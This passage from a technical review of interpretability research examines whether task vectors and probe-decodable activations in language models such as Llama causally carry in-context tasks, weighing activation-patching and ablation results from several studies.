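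Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate results that the model doesn't store in a single activation. Overwriting the colon's activation may also erase something that earlier layers had put there. The missing information may also belong on the query's own words. In a few-shot prompt, "gold" and "indigo" come after the examples, so the model can mark them as items to count. In the patched run, it processes them without any examples, and changing the colon's activation afterwards can't undo that. The small copying models of Bruijns and colleagues probably kept the deciding information on the final string in the same way.

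*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives a clearer case of a task that the model can do but a single vector can't transfer. The task combines capitalising with its inverse, lower-casing, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". With ten examples, Llama-7B was always right on this task, while patching in a vector gave the right answer 55% of the time. Patching could produce the correct letter, but whether it was upper or lower case was almost random. Patching was 91% accurate for capitalising alone and 99% accurate for lower-casing alone.

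The paper's explanation is that a task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted mixture of the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, one example that pairs an input vector *x* with an output vector *y* gives a prediction proportional to

*y* (*x*·*q*)

for any query *q*. Whatever the query is, this is a multiple of the same *y*. A rule of this form can turn *x* into *y* and *y* back into *x* only if *y* = *x* or *y* = −*x*. The first case is copying, and the second is roughly what one might expect for antonyms. Patched vectors did well on both, with 98% and 73% accuracy. The mathematics applies to a much simpler model than Llama, but the same limit is easy to see in words, since the single example "a → A" can't show whether the rule is to capitalise or to switch case.

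Inserting several vectors at once helped only slightly. In Llama-13B, it raised accuracy on the combined tasks from 60.4% to 61.8% with one example in the prompt, and from 70.4% to 72.5% with four.

Longer answers cause a different problem, because the model may need different information at each step. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, asked Llama-3-8B to turn descriptions of cars into records listing colour, city and model. They compared the usual vector, taken just before the whole answer, with activations taken from the matching place inside an example's answer. For the colour, the matching place is just before the example's own colour. The table shows the average probability of the correct word over 100 test cases:

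| Word to predict | No patch | Vector from before the whole answer | Activation from the matching place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| City | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The usual vector made almost no difference. The activation from the matching place worked even though the example's car was green and the new car was, say, red, so it must have encoded the task of giving the new car's colour rather than the word "green". Patching also helped the model predict the labels "color", "city" and "model", but that is less informative because the labels are the same in every record, and the activation could have just contained the next word.

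Li and colleagues' mixed tasks, which apply a different rule to each item, follow the same pattern. A vector taken from the colon before the answer produced only the first part of the answer. Inserting that vector at the comma before the next part gave at most 0.4% accuracy, while inserting an activation from the matching comma gave 20–46%, depending on the model. Neither helped much with later parts.

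### Replacing all the examples' answers

Cheng and Zhang argue that probing accuracy "completely fails to predict causal importance". Their main experiments tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer model, on eight tasks: capitalising a word, giving its first letter, repeating it, giving its length, doubling a number, naming a sentiment, giving an antonym and continuing a pattern of letters. Given five examples, the model was 96–100% accurate on every task.

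Nearest-centroid probes identified the task perfectly from layer 4 onwards at both the last token of the examples and a separator token. At the first token of the query, their accuracy reached 83.3%. The probes may have needed little information about the rules to score perfectly, because the last token of an example is part of its answer, and the answers in several of the tasks have a recognisable format.

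In this patching test, the receiving prompt had five examples of a different task, whereas Hendel and colleagues used a prompt without examples. The inserted activation, an average over ten prompts, therefore had to override competing evidence. Replacing the activation at the last example token or the first query token didn't transfer the task at any of the 28 layers, and neither did replacing the separator's activation at layer 14. Setting the last example token's activation to zero or to random values left accuracy at 100%, so the model didn't need it.

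Replacing many activations together gave a very different result. The next table shows how often the model capitalised the query when the prompt's own examples repeated each word. All the replacements were at layer 8:

| Activations replaced | Capitalised the query |
|---|---|
| All tokens of all examples | 96% |
| All answer tokens | 94% |
| All input tokens | 0% |
| All tokens of the last example | 0% |

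The first two rates come from 50 trials each, so they differ by a single trial. Over three task pairs that transferred well, replacing only ten random answer tokens worked 10% of the time, while replacing all of them, about 19, worked 90% of the time. This is consistent with the examples being redundant, because any answers left in place still indicate the original task.

Replacing all the example tokens worked 96% of the time at layer 8, but only 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. By the later layers, the model had apparently already moved what it needed out of the examples. This fits with the finding that patching the answer colon works best about halfway through the network, since the information has to reach the colon first.

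Few other pairs transferred as well. Cheng and Zhang report an average transfer rate of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs, although the rates in their full matrix average about 12%. Only seven pairs reached 50%, and all of them involved capitalising, repeating, length or doubling.

Some failures were unavoidable because the queries came from the receiving task. When the inserted task was doubling, the model had to double a word or a string of letters, and all seven of those pairs scored 0%. Capitalising, by contrast, transferred to the doubling task 100% of the time, but capitalising "5" gives "5", so the model only had to copy the number. The average is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model can adopt an inserted task that makes sense for the query.

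### Does the model store answer formats?

Cheng and Zhang conclude from these results that the model stores templates for the format of the answer rather than an abstract task. Their best evidence comes from pairs that share an operation but differ in format. Transfer was 0% between capitalising with a full stop and without one, and 0% between giving a length as "5" and as "five", but 90% between "word word" and "word, word". In the sentiment task, transfer was still 95–100% when the labels changed from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad", so a template would have to be more general than a list of specific words.

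Format affects whether patching works, but the evidence doesn't show that the model stores only format. The pair that reached 96% had quite different formats, "CAT" and "cat cat". Length transferred to capitalising 100% of the time, although "3" and "CAT" have less in common than "CAT" and "CAT.". Cheng and Zhang identify the number of tokens in the answer as the critical factor, but they also report that differences in token count did not correlate significantly with transfer.

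The full stop also adds a token to every answer, so the inserted activations may not have lined up with the tokens they replaced. If the full stops stayed in place, the model could still read them. Neither problem would explain the failure between "5" and "five", so that failure is better evidence for the format claim.

They also found that adding noise to the first query token cut accuracy by 53–100% up to layer 14, whereas noise at the last example token had no effect. They take this as a sign that information about the task passes through the query. But the query token also holds the word that the model has to capitalise or measure, so noise there could prevent a correct answer even if the task information is intact.

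Most importantly, Cheng and Zhang never patched the final token before the answer on its own, although task vectors had already been shown to work there. Hendel and colleagues had patched it in a prompt with competing examples, and the model followed the inserted task 78% of the time. The title's claim that single-position intervention fails therefore holds only for the positions tested. The experiments also cover few tasks, and many of the rates, including all those in the full matrix, come from ten trials. A replication in three other small models also used ten trials each, and success rates for the pair in the table were 40–90%.

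*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches several places at once and uses better-matched rules. The third item repeats the first in the ABA rule and the second in the ABB rule, so the same words can be used in both. Copying the outputs of selected attention heads from a 10-shot prompt into a 1-shot prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on ABA and from 57% to 93% on ABB. Patching only the heads that retrieve the answer gave 67% accuracy on ABA.

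Adding the earlier heads to the patch raised accuracy from 67% to 88%, which suggests that the model uses information about the rule. The paper argues that the patch must have supplied more than the answer itself, because inserting the answer would have matched the 10-shot accuracy of 99%. This is weaker evidence, since an imperfectly inserted answer could also give 88%.

### Do better-separated tasks respond more to patching?

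Han and colleagues come closer to showing that the model uses what a probe can decode. They replaced the activation just before the answer with an average from prompts in which Llama-3.1-8B had inferred the task correctly. Accuracy rose by up to about 14% for well-separated tasks, such as finding nouns or applying AND, but by only about 2% for tasks that overlapped with the no-rule class, such as XOR. Inserting the average for the no-rule class lowered accuracy by up to 15% on the well-separated tasks and about 6% on the overlapping ones.

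This is expected if the later layers use the differences that the decodability score measures. However, a task that the model does badly has little accuracy to lose, which could explain the smaller drop for XOR. Patching in the average for AND might also just make the model write mostly zeros. Always answering 00000 is right on 24% of AND problems, so a patch could help without carrying the operator. The same concern applies to simple tasks, where pushing the model towards city names could already help it name a capital. A successful patch shows that the model uses something in the activation, but matched tasks are needed to show that it uses the rule.

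This problem doesn't arise in the small transformers that Han and colleagues trained on four regression tasks, because inputs and outputs have the same distributions in every task. Once the four tasks had separate clusters, inserting another task's average activation raised the error for every pair, and inserting the task's own average lowered it. In that setting, the model clearly used the information that separated the tasks.

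They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the part-of-speech and logical-operator tasks, changing either the first ten or the last ten of its 32 layers:

| Layers trained | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Operators: decodability | Operators: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |

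Han and colleagues take the larger gains from training the early layers as evidence that clearer task representations improve performance. They may well be right, but training the early layers changes everything the later layers receive. The model could have learned to compute the operators better while learning to recognise them. Attributing the gain to decodability would require an experiment that improved only the separation between tasks.

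The scores in the last row could not have changed, because decodability was highest at layers 13 and 15, and training layers 23 to 32 can't affect activations in earlier layers. Accuracy still rose from 26% to 66%, so the last ten layers must have got enough information about the operator, either from the activation at the answer or by attending to the examples again. A Task Decodability of 0.43 therefore didn't mean that the model lacked this information. The information may have been in a form that a nearest-neighbour score detects poorly, or at tokens that the score doesn't cover.

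### Used but unreadable, and readable but unused

Nadaf's function vectors seem to show the opposite mismatch, where an intervention works even though the correct answer can't be decoded with the model's own output layer. The result doesn't directly concern task probes, because they decode the task label, not the answer. The mismatch occurred in ten of 72 combinations of task and model, and a small neural network could recover the answer in five of the ten.

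Differences in scoring probably account for part of the gap. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a function vector for country–capital gave 88% accuracy, counting an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. The decoder was scored only on the next token. Even with the vector added, the decoder ranked the answer among the ten likeliest tokens at most 7.8% of the time. At the final layer, the decoder's output is the model's own prediction. If the test included that layer, many of the correct answers must have come after the first token, or begun with a different token from the one used to score the decoder.

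The most completely analysed case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't seem to need comes from very small models. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". Closing a bracket correctly requires finding the most recent one that is still open, but it doesn't require tracking the depth, meaning how many brackets are open in total.

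Depth was readable all the same. In four harder versions of the task, a linear probe explained 71–89% of its variation. The experimenters then removed the probe's directions from the activations, using

*h*′ = *h* − *Ph*,

where *P* projects the activation onto those directions. Accuracy on distant bracket pairs didn't fall at all. By contrast, preventing the second attention layer from looking at the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1 point.

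The model may still use the information that the probe reads. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine where the model attends. The share of attention on the matching bracket then fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. They removed 8 to 32 of only 64 dimensions, so some damage was likely whatever those directions represented. But the test suggests that the model may use the information to find the bracket and not need it afterwards, in which case removing it from the final activations would be too late to have an effect.

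The same kind of removal could test whether the model uses the signal at "Q" in the list operations. An experimenter could take ordinary 8-shot prompts for reversing five words and remove the direction that separates reversing from shifting, in one run at every "Q" and in another at every answer colon. The removal would have to start in the early layers, or the model might already have used the signal. If accuracy fell only when the direction was removed at the answer colons, the model would not need the signal at "Q" for that task, even though a probe can read it.
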